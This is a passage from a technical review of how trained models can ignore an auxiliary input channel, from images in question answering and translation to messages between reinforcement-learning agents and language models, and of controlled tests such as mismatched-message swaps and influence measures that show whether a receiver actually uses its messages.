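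A penalty on the question can also remove information that the model needs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that if the adversary is too strong, a model cannot learn that "What color" calls for a colour. In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) show a model trained this way answering "beach" to a question whose answer had to be an animal.

The 2026 video experiments by Shin, Kim and Kim showed that newer and much larger models still have the problem. Discarding guessable questions did not prevent it there. The VQA history suggests this is because the remaining questions still contain regularities that a model can learn. Balanced pairs target those regularities directly, because the same question appears with two answers.

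### Translating with the wrong picture

Multimodal translation systems receive a sentence and an image that it describes. Most early work used Multi30K, a set of about 30,000 captioned photographs with translations, and systems given the image often scored no better than systems given only the sentence.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, Elliott (2018) tested three trained English–German systems by shuffling the images, so that each sentence came with a picture of something else. He scored the translations with Meteor, which measures similarity to a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The system that fed the image into its representation of the output words scored 57.3 with both the right and the wrong images. The system that used the image to set the decoder's starting state dropped from 57.0 to 56.8 with the wrong images, and the one that could attend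 to separate regions of the image dropped from 55.0 to 53.3. This last system depended most on the image but had the lowest scores, so ranking the systems by score would not have shown how much each one used the image.

Elliott also compared the probability each system gave the reference translation when it had the right image and when it had the wrong one. By this measure the first system was sensitive to the image and the second was not, the reverse of the Meteor result. Only the system with attention was sensitive by both measures. A system's output can stay the same while its probabilities shift, and a shift can be statistically detectable but too small to matter to a reader.

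The image was rarely needed to translate the sentence. The German translators had worked without seeing the photographs, and an earlier study that Elliott cites found that only 13% of the German evaluation sentences needed correcting to reflect the picture. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues tested this explanation in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019). They trained and tested systems on English-to-French translation with words removed from the English sentences. When they masked the nouns that named the main things in the picture, about a quarter of all words, the best system with images beat the text-only system by 4.2 Meteor points. Giving it the wrong images lowered its score by 9.7 points, well below that of the text-only system.

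Another experiment used only the first few words of each sentence. The table gives Meteor scores for one image-using architecture. The "wrong image throughout" system was trained and tested on mismatched images.

| Words kept | Right image | Wrong image at test | Wrong image throughout | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| 12 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
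| 20 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| All | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The architecture could always use images, and how much it used them depended on how much the text left open. The fourth column also shows that a system trained on unrelated images learned to ignore them and translated about as well as one with no images, whereas a system that had learned to rely on the image translated worse when the image was wrong.

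Caglayan and colleagues masked the training sentences too, so their result does not show that a system trained on complete sentences would use the image when a sentence was ambiguous, or that masking improves the translation of complete sentences. *Good for Misconceived Reasons* (2021) supports their main finding with two models designed to show how much they used the image. Images helped when the text was limited. With complete sentences, the gains over text-only systems came from regularisation, meaning that the extra input made training more robust without supplying useful content. A trained message channel could improve a system's performance in the same way.

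### Which remedies suit a message channel

Weakening the easy input can also be applied to receiving models, but developers need to choose carefully what to hide. For a receiver trained with teacher forcing, word dropout would hide some of the earlier tokens of the reference answer. In the household example, hiding the first "bathroom" in the answer would make the message useful again for predicting the second. A developer could also mask facts in the prompt, if the sender has them and the message can carry them. Otherwise, masking only trains the receiver to guess. Hiding too much can hurt performance, as it did for Bowman and colleagues. A receiver that will see complete prompts in use also needs to see some in training.

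VAE researchers sometimes chose a less powerful decoder. Weakening the receiver makes less sense in latent communication, where the goal is usually to add something to a capable language model.

Training data whose answers depend on both inputs carry over best to communication channels, and they are easier to make for messages than for photographs. A developer can keep the prompt fixed, change the facts given to the sender and change the answer to match, without searching for a similar image. For the robot, the developer would repeat the same request with the mug in each of the four rooms equally often. Using the message could then reduce the loss by at most 1.386 nats, up from 0.940. Repeating the prompt with different answers also stops the receiver from memorising an answer for each prompt, since the prompt no longer identifies the answer even within the training set.

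This works only when the sender knows something the receiver doesn't. If both see the same arithmetic problem, it has only one correct answer, so the example can't be paired with a second version that has a different answer. The message can then contribute computation but not new facts, and the developer has to choose problems that the receiver can't solve alone.

Penalties on single-input solutions are harder to apply here. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' adversary needs a separate representation of the question, which many VQA models had. A transformer that reads the message among its input embeddings mixes prompt and message from the first layers, and a frozen receiver can't change its representation of the prompt anyway. The prompt also contains the task, so removing everything in it that helps predict the answer would do harm.

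A penalty based on mismatched inputs doesn't need a separate representation. In 2018, Elliott proposed a similar idea for future work, a training objective that makes a translation system perform better with the right image than with a random one. A developer can easily get mismatched messages from the same training batch. But a model can widen the difference by doing worse with the wrong input instead of better with the right one, and Teney and colleagues' results show how much harm this can do. When the prompt is enough to determine the answer, the penalty also pushes the receiver away from a correct response.

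KL annealing has no direct counterpart in most message channels, because the receiver's ordinary loss has no information penalty to delay. It becomes relevant if a developer adds a penalty to keep messages short or compressed. He et al.'s remedy for the lagging encoder transfers more naturally, since a randomly initialised adapter also lags behind a pretrained receiver. Updating the adapter several times for each receiver update would give the message time to become readable before the receiver learned to ignore it. This would help with timing, but it would not make a redundant message useful.

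## What did experiments with reinforcement-learning agents show about ignored messages?

In research on emergent communication, two or more agents learn a task by trial and error and can send each other messages that have no agreed meaning at the start. The agents earn rewards for doing the task well, so if one sees something that another needs to know, both can earn more by settling on signals for it. A shared code may then develop without anyone designing it. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) traces this research to David Lewis's signalling game, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. Success in that game depends on communication, but in richer environments agents can also act on what they see for themselves, so a high reward does not prove that the messages matter.

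### Signalling without listening

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) studied one of the simplest settings in which agents can both send messages and act. In their matrix communication games, two agents each choose an action, and each agent has a payoff matrix that gives its reward for every pair of choices. Both agents see both matrices. One agent, chosen at random, sends a message, the other replies, and then they act at the same time. Sending a message does not reduce an agent's reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The games had two, four or eight actions, with four, six or ten possible messages.

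The terms positive signalling and positive listening come from this paper. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically dependent on its observations or actions. It shows positive listening if, for some message $m$ from another agent,

$$\lVert \pi(o,\mathbf{0})-\pi(o,m)\rVert > 0,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $o$ is its observation, $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros in place of the message, and the distance compares how play is expected to continue. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that almost any agent able to communicate will meet both definitions to some degree, so researchers need to measure how strongly it does so.

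In experiments by Lowe and colleagues, agents did not learn to communicate when the payoffs stayed the same in every round. When the researchers drew new payoffs each round, each agent's messages began to predict its own next action. The researchers measured this with *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between the two. To anyone looking at the policies, the agents would have seemed to be announcing their moves.

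They then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. Nothing an agent sent could now affect anything, yet speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
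| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Scrambling the messages also barely changed the rewards. In the two-action games, for example, the average was 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

The last two rows explain the correlation. In the ordinary design, one network computed hidden activations, and two output layers turned these into an action and a message. To choose well, the network had to make the activations for different actions easy to tell apart. The message layer used the same activations, so it tended to produce different messages for different intended actions even when its weights were random. Separate networks removed most of the correlation, though some remained in the four-action games.

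To find out why the receivers did not learn to use a message that predicted the other agent's move, Lowe and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict that move with and without the message. Leaving out the message made little difference because the payoff matrices already revealed about as much about the move. The experiment therefore shows that signalling can occur without listening, but not that agents will ignore messages they need.

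The receivers' weights also did not reveal that the agents were ignoring messages. The message weights were about as large as the payoff weights. If they had all been zero, the message could not have had any effect.

### Causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues give an example where measuring the correlation between messages and the receiver's actions also fails to show that the receiver uses the messages. The sender always announces its action truthfully, and the receiver always makes the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, each reply is best equally often, whatever the sender announces. Averaged over many games, messages and replies look unrelated, although the receiver uses every message.

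Their alternative is the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). The experimenter holds one situation fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn and records its action probabilities. If $p(m)$ is the weight given to message $m$, the receiver's average policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_m p(m)\,\pi(a\mid o,m),$$

and the influence in that situation is

$$\mathrm{CIC}(o)=\sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a\mid o,m)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\bar\pi(a\mid o)}.$$

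This score is the mutual information between a message set by the experimenter and the receiver's next action, averaged over many situations.

Take a receiver that can go left or right and two equally likely messages. After one message it goes left with probability 0.9, and after the other with probability 0.1. Its average probability of going left is 0.5, so

$$\mathrm{CIC}=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368\text{ nats}.$$

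A receiver that always obeyed the message would have a CIC score of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. One that went left 70% of the time after either message would score zero, even if it froze when it got no message. A receiver that froze in this way would still count as listening under the formal definition of positive listening, which compares behavior after a message with behavior after zeros, whereas CIC compares behavior after different messages.

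Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, similarly tighten the definition by counting how many alternative messages would change the receiver's action. They call this number the sensitivity of the receiver's listening. A receiver that reacts only to silence has a sensitivity of one.

Lowe and colleagues' algorithm weights each message by $p(m)$, its probability under the sender's policy. If the sender in the example chose the first message 99% of the time, the same receiver would score only 0.017 nats, and with a completely predictable sender it would score zero. CIC can therefore be low because the sender rarely varies its message in a given situation, even if the receiver is not ignoring it. Weighting all messages equally avoids this problem.

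The paper's scores are also easy to misread, because messages with no effect receive the minimum score, which is the logarithm of the number of messages rather than zero. With four messages, this minimum is 1.386. The average score in the two-action games was 1.408, only 0.022 above the minimum. The excess was 0.005 with four actions and too small to show at three decimal places with eight. The score was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games.

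CIC measures influence rather than benefit, so a receiver that consistently misread its messages could score highly. Its one-step form also misses delayed effects. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) tested for such effects by replacing a token the receiver had been given and measuring the receiver's behaviour two decisions later. When no newer message had arrived, the replacement lowered the probability of the correct action by 0.45.

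### Why removing the channel is a poor test

Lowe and colleagues advise against testing a trained system by switching off the channel and seeing whether the reward falls, because neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those they trained on. An agent that has always received a message may fail when it receives zeros instead, even if the messages never contained anything useful. The reward then drops because the input is unfamiliar. For example, a household robot might stall in the hallway without a message but go to the kitchen whatever the message says.

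Lowe and colleagues recommend training one system with a channel and another without it, so that neither is tested on unfamiliar input. They regard a higher reward from the first system as sufficient evidence of communication. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) caution that the channel adds capacity to the network, which may help an agent learn even if it never uses the channel to communicate. Training with scrambled messages, as in Lowe and colleagues' experiment, may be a better control because the agents have the same architecture and still receive messages, but the messages contain no information.

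An unchanged reward is also inconclusive. Agents can sometimes coordinate as well through a learned convention as through communication, so they may be communicating even when their reward is no higher than a convention would achieve.

Later work still often uses rewards to judge whether agents listen to messages. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats average reward as an indirect measure of positive listening. In one of its games, five agents try to pull five different levers, and each sees only its own identification number. Without messages they did little better than chance, so a higher reward is fairly good evidence of communication there. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise measures listening by the reward gained when communication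 is enabled. It also describes a blind agent turning towards its prey as soon as another agent broadcasts that it has found the prey. Such evidence is much weaker in a task that the receiver could do without help.

Even when a receiver uses its messages, they may not mean what researchers expect. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to communicate about pairs of photographs and did nearly as well when researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. The agents were probably comparing superficial visual properties instead of naming objects. In other experiments, agents passed information through the number of turns they took, regardless of what they sent in each turn.

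### Rewarding the sender for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of the same measure independently and used it for training. After each message, they compared the receiver's action probabilities given that message with its average probabilities over the messages the sender might have sent. The sender's reward for influencing receiver $j$ was

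$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a^j\mid m,s^j)\,\|\,p(a^j\mid s^j)\big),$$

where $s^j$ is what the receiver sees. Averaged over messages, this equals the mutual information that CIC measures. The receiver's actions were trained only on rewards from the game, so it was free to ignore anything unhelpful. Jaques and colleagues therefore expected that a sender could gain influence only by being informative.

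The experiments tested the effect of rewarding senders for influencing other agents. They used two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. For most of training, agents with the influence reward earned more collectively than agents with the same channel and only the game's rewards. In one game, Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no game reward. Agents without the influence reward showed almost no coordination through messages.

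Influence was also rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. The researchers found clear coordination between messages and actions only when they looked at those steps. A receiver can thus depend heavily on a few messages and ignore the rest, much as a language model may need a message for only a few of its prompts.

Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also earned more reward. The correlation was 0.67 in the game Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the messages were useful, but the settings could have affected both influence and reward. They also point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that misled others would have lost influence. Agents that meet only once may not have that incentive to send honest messages.

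### Rewarding the receiver for listening

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, first asked why channels go unused. If the sender's messages are random, the receiver gains nothing by reading them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative. A small change by either agent may not be enough to start communication, because when the task has a single best policy without messages, a receiver should still ignore messages that are only slightly better than random. Rewards for randomness, which researchers often add to encourage exploration, also push the sender back towards random messages.

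Their solution was to give each agent a reason to begin before the other did. The sender's loss encourages messages that vary overall but are fairly consistent in any one situation:

$$L_{\text{signal}}=-\lambda H(M)+\big(H(M\mid x)-H_{\text{target}}\big)^2.$$

Here $H(M)$ is the entropy of the messages overall, $H(M\mid x)$ is their entropy given what the sender has experienced, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Eccles and colleagues typically set the target for $H(M\mid x)$ at about half the maximum entropy. A target of zero would give each situation exactly one message, but training the agents to maximise mutual information directly had led to poor solutions.

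The receiver's loss encourages its action probabilities to depend on the messages:

$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\bar\pi(a\mid x')\big|,$$

where $x$ is now the receiver's history and $x'$ is the same history without messages. For the receiver that goes left with probability 0.9 or 0.1, the average policy is 0.5 for each action, so the loss is $-0.8$ after either message. A receiver that ignores messages has a loss of zero. The separation loss used in latent communication has the same idea, although it compares two messages instead of comparing a message with none.

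The researchers computed $\bar\pi$ by running the receiver's own network with zeros in place of the messages, and they trained this output to match the receiver's average behaviour when it did get messages. Without this extra training, a receiver could satisfy the loss by acting one way when it got any message and another way when it got zeros. Once $\bar\pi$ has learned the average, reacting only to the presence of a message doesn't help satisfy the loss. When the researchers searched for settings on their first task, omitting the extra training gave worse results.

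In that task, the sender saw an image of one handwritten digit and the receiver saw another. The sender sent one of 20 possible messages, and the receiver then had to give the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the best possible average reward was 0.1. Eccles and colleagues ran each condition 50 times and counted a run as good if its final reward exceeded 0.2.

| Added training term | Good runs, digit sums | Good runs, Treasure Hunt |
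|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening loss | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling loss | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In Treasure Hunt, one agent could find the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search several tunnels. A run counted as good if it beat the highest final reward from 50 runs without communication.

The digit task also let the researchers calculate how much each agent could gain by using the channel better. The sender's potential gain rose first with the listening loss, and the receiver's rose first with the signalling loss. This fits the explanation that each loss gives the other agent something to learn from, after which the ordinary reward drives further learning.

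To check that messages had the intended effect in Treasure Hunt, Eccles and colleagues replaced the sender's messages with the symbol most associated with one tunnel, sent repeatedly. In a typical successful run, the receiver reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when it received the sender's own messages. However, the sender had learned to report mainly on the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. The losses made communication much more likely to begin, but the agents still often settled on a code that left out useful information.

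A listening loss based only on the latest message did not help in the same experiments. The version that worked compared how the receiver behaved with all earlier messages and with none, which encouraged it to use information from several steps earlier.

Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the sender for influence, as Jaques and colleagues had done. This reward produced no good runs on the digit task and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. Their explanation is that a sender facing a fixed receiver can maximise its influence without making its messages depend on what it sees. In the digit task, the sender never seemed to gain any influence at all. Jaques and colleagues had succeeded in different games, so the two results do not conflict, but they suggest that the receiver's loss is the more direct remedy when the receiver is the reason the channel fails.

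### What changes with pretrained language models

In the digit task, both agents started with no skill, and the receiver could earn almost no reward on its own. A pretrained receiver, by contrast, can often answer from its prompt before it has learned to read the sender's states.

Unlike the reinforcement-learning agents, a sender in latent communication doesn't have to invent a code, because its hidden states already contain information about what it has read and is about to write. Lowe and colleagues found that even an untrained message layer could show positive signalling because it read the same activations as the action layer. Latent communication sends such activations directly, so some positive signalling is almost guaranteed, and finding the sender's plan in its message is weak evidence that the models are communicating. Training mostly has to teach the receiver to use the message.

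Continuous messages make that part easier in one respect. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that gradients can pass back through a continuous channel as though the two agents were one large network. An adapter can therefore learn from gradients passed back through the receiver, whereas the agents in Eccles and colleagues' experiments passed no gradients to each other.

High-dimensional messages are harder to test because an experimenter can try every message in a four-symbol channel but not every possible sequence of hidden states. For larger problems, Lowe and colleagues suggested sampling messages from the sender, and Zhang and Emu adapted CIC to language models by comparing messages from the current example with messages from others. High-dimensional messages also give a receiver many more meaningless features to react to. Eccles and colleagues warned that most ways of making actions depend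 on messages are unhelpful even in small games, and a loss that rewards any difference rewards useful and useless reactions alike.

Some recent experiments with language models separate types of influence that a single CIC score would combine. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) recalculates a model's action probabilities for the same prompt under seven conditions, including the partner's real message, the model's own text attributed to the partner, unrelated text formatted like a partner's message, and no message. Comparing these probabilities can show whether the model is reacting to the message's content, its supposed source, or the mere presence of text.

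*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) examines how a message changes the receiver's activations. When the researchers substituted the changes caused by a different message, these reproduced 41% of the original message's effect on the answer scores in Gemma-3-4B and 55% in Qwen3-4B, two small open models. A large part of the effect was therefore not specific to the original message.

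Gazzaev and colleagues changed a fact given to the sender and checked whether the receiver's answer changed to match it. With their smaller model on synthetic questions, the answer changed in 89.4% of examples but matched the new fact in only 72.9%. In the other 16.5% of examples, the message influenced the receiver, but the new answer did not match the new fact. CIC alone would not distinguish these examples from the ones that matched.

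## How can one test whether a receiver uses its messages?

The most direct test is to run the receiver again on the same examples with different messages. If it does worse when each message is replaced with one from another example, it depends on something specific to the original message. An experimenter can also remove the message, replace it with noise, or change one fact in it. Zhang and Emu combined several of these comparisons in their July 2026 audit of LatentMAS.

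### Running the test

1. Run the sender on every test example and save its messages.
2. Give the receiver its usual prompt and the matched message, and score the answer.
3. Repeat with each replacement message, keeping the prompt, weights, decoding settings and limit on answer length the same.
4. Score every answer by the same rules, and count unreadable answers as wrong.
5. Compare the scores example by example.

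Zhang and Emu make the swap after the sender has finished its message and before the receiving side begins to process it. In a system that sends hidden states, they make it before the adapter, so the swap tests the adapter and the receiver together. If the answers stay the same, the experimenter still has to find out whether the adapter removed the content or the receiver ignored it. In a cache, they replace only the entries that the sender produced. Everything else that passes between the models must stay the same. For example, if the sender also writes a text summary, the receiver must get the same summary every time.

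Experimenters also check the code that swaps the messages. If they insert the matched message in place of a mismatched one, they must get the original result. If they block the receiver's access to the message, the results must be the same for every message. These checks catch differences that come from something other than the message. They don't catch a failed swap, where the new message never reaches the receiver and every answer stays the same, just as if the receiver had ignored the message. To rule that out, experimenters can run the same code on a task that the receiver cannot solve without the message, as Cheng and colleagues did with their nonsense strings.

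### Choosing the replacements

The table lists the explanation that each replacement rules out if the matched message scores higher. The changed-fact replacement instead tests whether the receiver's answer changes to fit the new fact.

| Replacement | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No message | The system does as well without the channel |
| Zeros | Any input of the same size would do |
| Random noise with matched mean and variance | Any numbers with those statistics would do |
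| Mismatched message | Any message from this sender would do |
| Receiver's own message, with equal compute | The receiver only needed more computation |
| Message with one fact changed | The receiver reacts to messages but not to this fact |

A developer can measure how much the channel contributes overall by removing the message and seeing how far the score drops. But as Lowe and colleagues warned, the score may drop only because the input is unfamiliar to the receiver. Leaving out the message in some training episodes avoids this problem.

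Zeros are not a neutral replacement for a message. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an earlier objection that zero is an arbitrary value for a network's activations, and warns that zeros can take a model far outside its normal operating range. A zeroed cache also affects attention in a way that an empty one does not. A key of zeros has a dot product of zero with any query, so attention still gives that position some weight, and its value of zeros dilutes the information from the receiver's own prompt.

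The effect of zeroing varies widely. When Cheng and colleagues zeroed LatentMAS messages, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 95.8% for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge but fell from 79.2% to 1.1% for Mistral-Nemo-12B on GSM8K. Mismatched messages changed either score by little more than a point. Unreadable answers also contribute to some low scores. In a version of Cheng and colleagues' private-facts test written as short paragraphs, about a quarter of the answers were readable with a zeroed cache, compared with 98% with a mismatched one.

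Noise is no safer. In the same researchers' tests on ordinary benchmarks, noise with matched mean and variance reduced accuracy to below 2% every time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that this happens because Gaussian noise may break a model's internal mechanisms by giving its layers inputs unlike those they normally process.

Different kinds of noise can also give very different results. With matched messages, Interlat's half-billion-parameter receiver completed 61.19% of household tasks of the kind it had trained on, while the variant with no communication completed 50.48%. Du and colleagues then replaced the messages with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance. The receiver completed 44.52% of tasks when the noise kept the messages' mean and 13.81% when it did not. With randomly rotated real messages, it completed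 59.05%. The content of the messages would therefore seem to add anywhere from about 2 to 47 percentage points, depending on the control.

These replacements are more informative when they do no harm, because a model that stays accurate when it gets noise did not need the content, while a model that fails may have needed it or may simply have broken down. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) studied models that generate vectors for their own use while reasoning about images. Replacing these vectors with noise of the same mean and standard deviation barely changed performance, but setting them close to zero made one version of a model repeat itself and perform much worse. An experimenter who had tried only the near-zero vectors could have concluded that the content was essential. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such systems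 and found, for each one, at least one uninformative replacement that left accuracy roughly the same.

A mismatched message avoids most of these problems because the sender produced it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes this argument for the equivalent swap inside a single model and calls it probably the most principled choice. If the experimenter shuffles the messages so that each example gets another example's message, the receiver sees the same set of messages and only the pairing changes. Zhang and Emu also choose mismatched messages of roughly the same length as the originals.

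However, shuffling preserves whatever the messages have in common. If every message on an arithmetic benchmark makes the receiver work step by step, a mismatched message does too. Any benefit from this is part of the system gain but not the pairing gain. An experimenter can look for it by using a message from a different benchmark, a control in Zhang and Emu's framework.

Some mismatched messages point to the right answer by chance. On questions with four equally likely options, a receiver that always followed its message would score about 25% with messages from other questions chosen at random. It would score 0% if the experimenter used only messages from questions with a different answer, as Gazzaev and colleagues did on their science questions. Both versions are valid, but the second gives a larger pairing gain for the same receiver.

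Changing a fact that only the sender has, then checking whether the receiver's answer changes to match, gives the most specific evidence. In another experiment by Gazzaev and colleagues, one model knew which of ten slots to look up, and another had a table of the codes in those slots. The first model had to send the slot and get the code back. When the researchers replaced a code in the table without changing the first model's prompt, the first model answered with the new code every time. This method can't be used on a benchmark that gives both models the same question, because the experimenter has no fact to change for the sender alone.

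A whole mismatched message can provide similar evidence if the experimenter looks at which wrong answers the receiver gives. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) did this within a single model. It moved a complete sequence of reasoning vectors from one problem to another and checked whether the model's answer shifted towards the first problem's answer.

### Splitting the system gain

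Accuracy with matched, mismatched and no messages is enough to split the system gain in two:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{matched}}-A_{\text{none}}}_{\text{system gain}}=\big(A_{\text{mismatched}}-A_{\text{none}}\big)+\underbrace{\big(A_{\text{matched}}-A_{\text{mismatched}}\big)}_{\text{pairing gain}}.$$

The term in the middle is the effect of getting a message from the wrong example instead of no message.

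Zhang and Emu applied this identity to LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They used four mismatched messages for each example and averaged the results. Effects in the table are in percentage points, and seeds are repeated runs with different random draws for the receiver's answers.

| Benchmark | Model | Examples | Seeds | System gain | Mismatched − none | Pairing gain |
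|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On MATH-500, messages raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15.00 points, but messages about other problems raised it by 8.33. The difference of 6.67 points is the pairing gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 12.50. For the larger model, messages about other problems produced about four-fifths of the gain, and the interval for the pairing gain included zero.

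It is odd that a message about a different problem helps so much. One possible explanation is output length. The receiver had at most 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer, and any output without a valid answer scored zero. A message that shortened the reasoning could therefore raise the score, whatever problem it came from.

For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the intervals for both the loss with mismatched messages and the pairing gain exclude zero. The estimates for Qwen3-8B have the opposite signs. On ARC-Challenge, the estimates are smaller and their intervals include zero.

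A pairing gain can be larger than the system gain because a wrong message can do worse than none. The household robot that used its messages has a pairing gain of 60 points but a system gain of only 20, because a wrong message lowers its score by 40 points compared with silence. In the science-question experiment by Gazzaev and colleagues, the pairing gain was 34.0 points and the system gain 8.2. Comparing only matched and mismatched messages would greatly overstate the value of these channels. A channel can even have a positive pairing gain and lower the overall score, as in the GSM8K estimates for Qwen3-4B, so the controls must always include silence.

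The identity is only arithmetic, as Cheng and colleagues note about their own version. The difference between mismatched messages and silence can combine the benefit of getting any message with the harm of wrong content. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs a well-formed message with no bearing on the answer. Cheng and colleagues made such messages by giving the sender irrelevant facts in the usual format. But these messages were not always neutral. In the version with short paragraphs, only about a fifth of the receiver's answers were readable.

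### Why a change in the output may not affect the score

Zhang and Emu also compare the receiver's output probabilities, because accuracy can miss changes in its output. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far two distributions are from their midpoint and ranges from 0 to 0.693 nats. They measure positive listening by comparing the output probabilities given the matched message with those given no message, and they calculate their version of the causal influence of communication (CIC) by using mismatched messages instead of no message.

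Suppose the robot's receiver chooses between the kitchen and the bathroom. It gives the kitchen a probability of 0.9 after the matched message and 0.6 after a mismatched one. The divergence is 0.063 nats, so the receiver is sensitive to the message. But if it always takes the more likely option, it goes to the kitchen both times and the score stays the same. A divergence also can't distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one, and neither can the original CIC.

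The audit found little connection between sensitivity and accuracy. In several runs with Qwen3-4B, the probabilities for the first output token changed a lot with both the presence and the identity of the message. But large changes on GSM8K or ARC-Challenge did not mean that messages improved the score. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where the first-token probabilities barely changed. A receiver may begin with the same stock phrase whatever the message and diverge in its reasoning only later. Zhang and Emu also measure the divergence along a reference answer, which can detect some of these later differences.

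### Does the content have to come from another model?

A pairing gain shows that content about the current example helps, but the receiver might have been able to produce that content itself. Adding a sender usually adds computation, because the sender works on the problem before the receiver starts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single models with text-based teams in three model families, at the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single models matched or beat the teams on multi-step reasoning questions.

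As a control, Zhang and Emu have the receiver write its own message, using the same interface and computing budget. They define the self-substitution gap as accuracy with the sender's message minus accuracy with the receiver's own. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the gap was −2.00 points, with an interval that included zero. Accuracy was higher with content about the current problem than with content about another problem, but there was no sign that the content had to come from a separate agent.

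On MATH-500, the gap was 6.67 points for Qwen3-4B, again with an interval that included zero, and 10.00 points for Qwen3-8B, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Qwen3-8B's system gain was also 10.00 points, so the receiver's own messages gave the same accuracy as no message. The sender's messages about unrelated problems gave 8.13 points more than either. A large gap can therefore mean that the receiver's own message was poor, rather than that the sender had useful information. The sender and receiver were copies of the same model, so any advantage of the sender's message presumably came from its instructions or its place in the sequence of agents.

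The result also depends on what information the sender has. If the sender has facts that the receiver lacks, a message the receiver writes itself cannot contain them, so a working channel should produce a large gap. If both models have the same question, the gap mainly shows whether splitting the work between them is better than giving one of them more computation.

### Why probing a message shows only signalling

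The comparisons so far all change what the receiver gets. The audit's remaining measure, positive signalling, is calculated without the receiver. Zhang and Emu estimate how much the message reveals about whether the sender's own answer is correct, then compare this with the estimate after shuffling the labels. A strong result would therefore be the same even if the receiver ignored every message.

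A message can also contain information for reasons unrelated to communication. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* analysed a system of four agents that pass hidden states to one another. Classifiers could identify an agent's task and role from those states with near-perfect accuracy. The states also contained information about whether the answer was correct, but so did the states of single models that did not communicate.

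A classifier may recover information from a model that the model doesn't need for its task. In experiments with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that classifiers could recover a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead removes a property from a model's representation and measures how the model's performance on its task changes. An experimenter could do the same with a message by removing the part that encodes the room and checking whether the robot goes elsewhere.

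Zhang and Emu propose the reverse procedure for finding which parts of a message matter. They start with a mismatched message, restore selected parts of the matched one, such as certain layers or positions, and calculate what fraction of the difference in the answer's log-probability this recovers. A value near 1 means that the restored parts account for nearly all of the difference.

A probe that finds no information in the messages is also weak evidence, because estimates of mutual information from a limited number of high-dimensional messages can miss information that is there. Zhang and Emu therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds.

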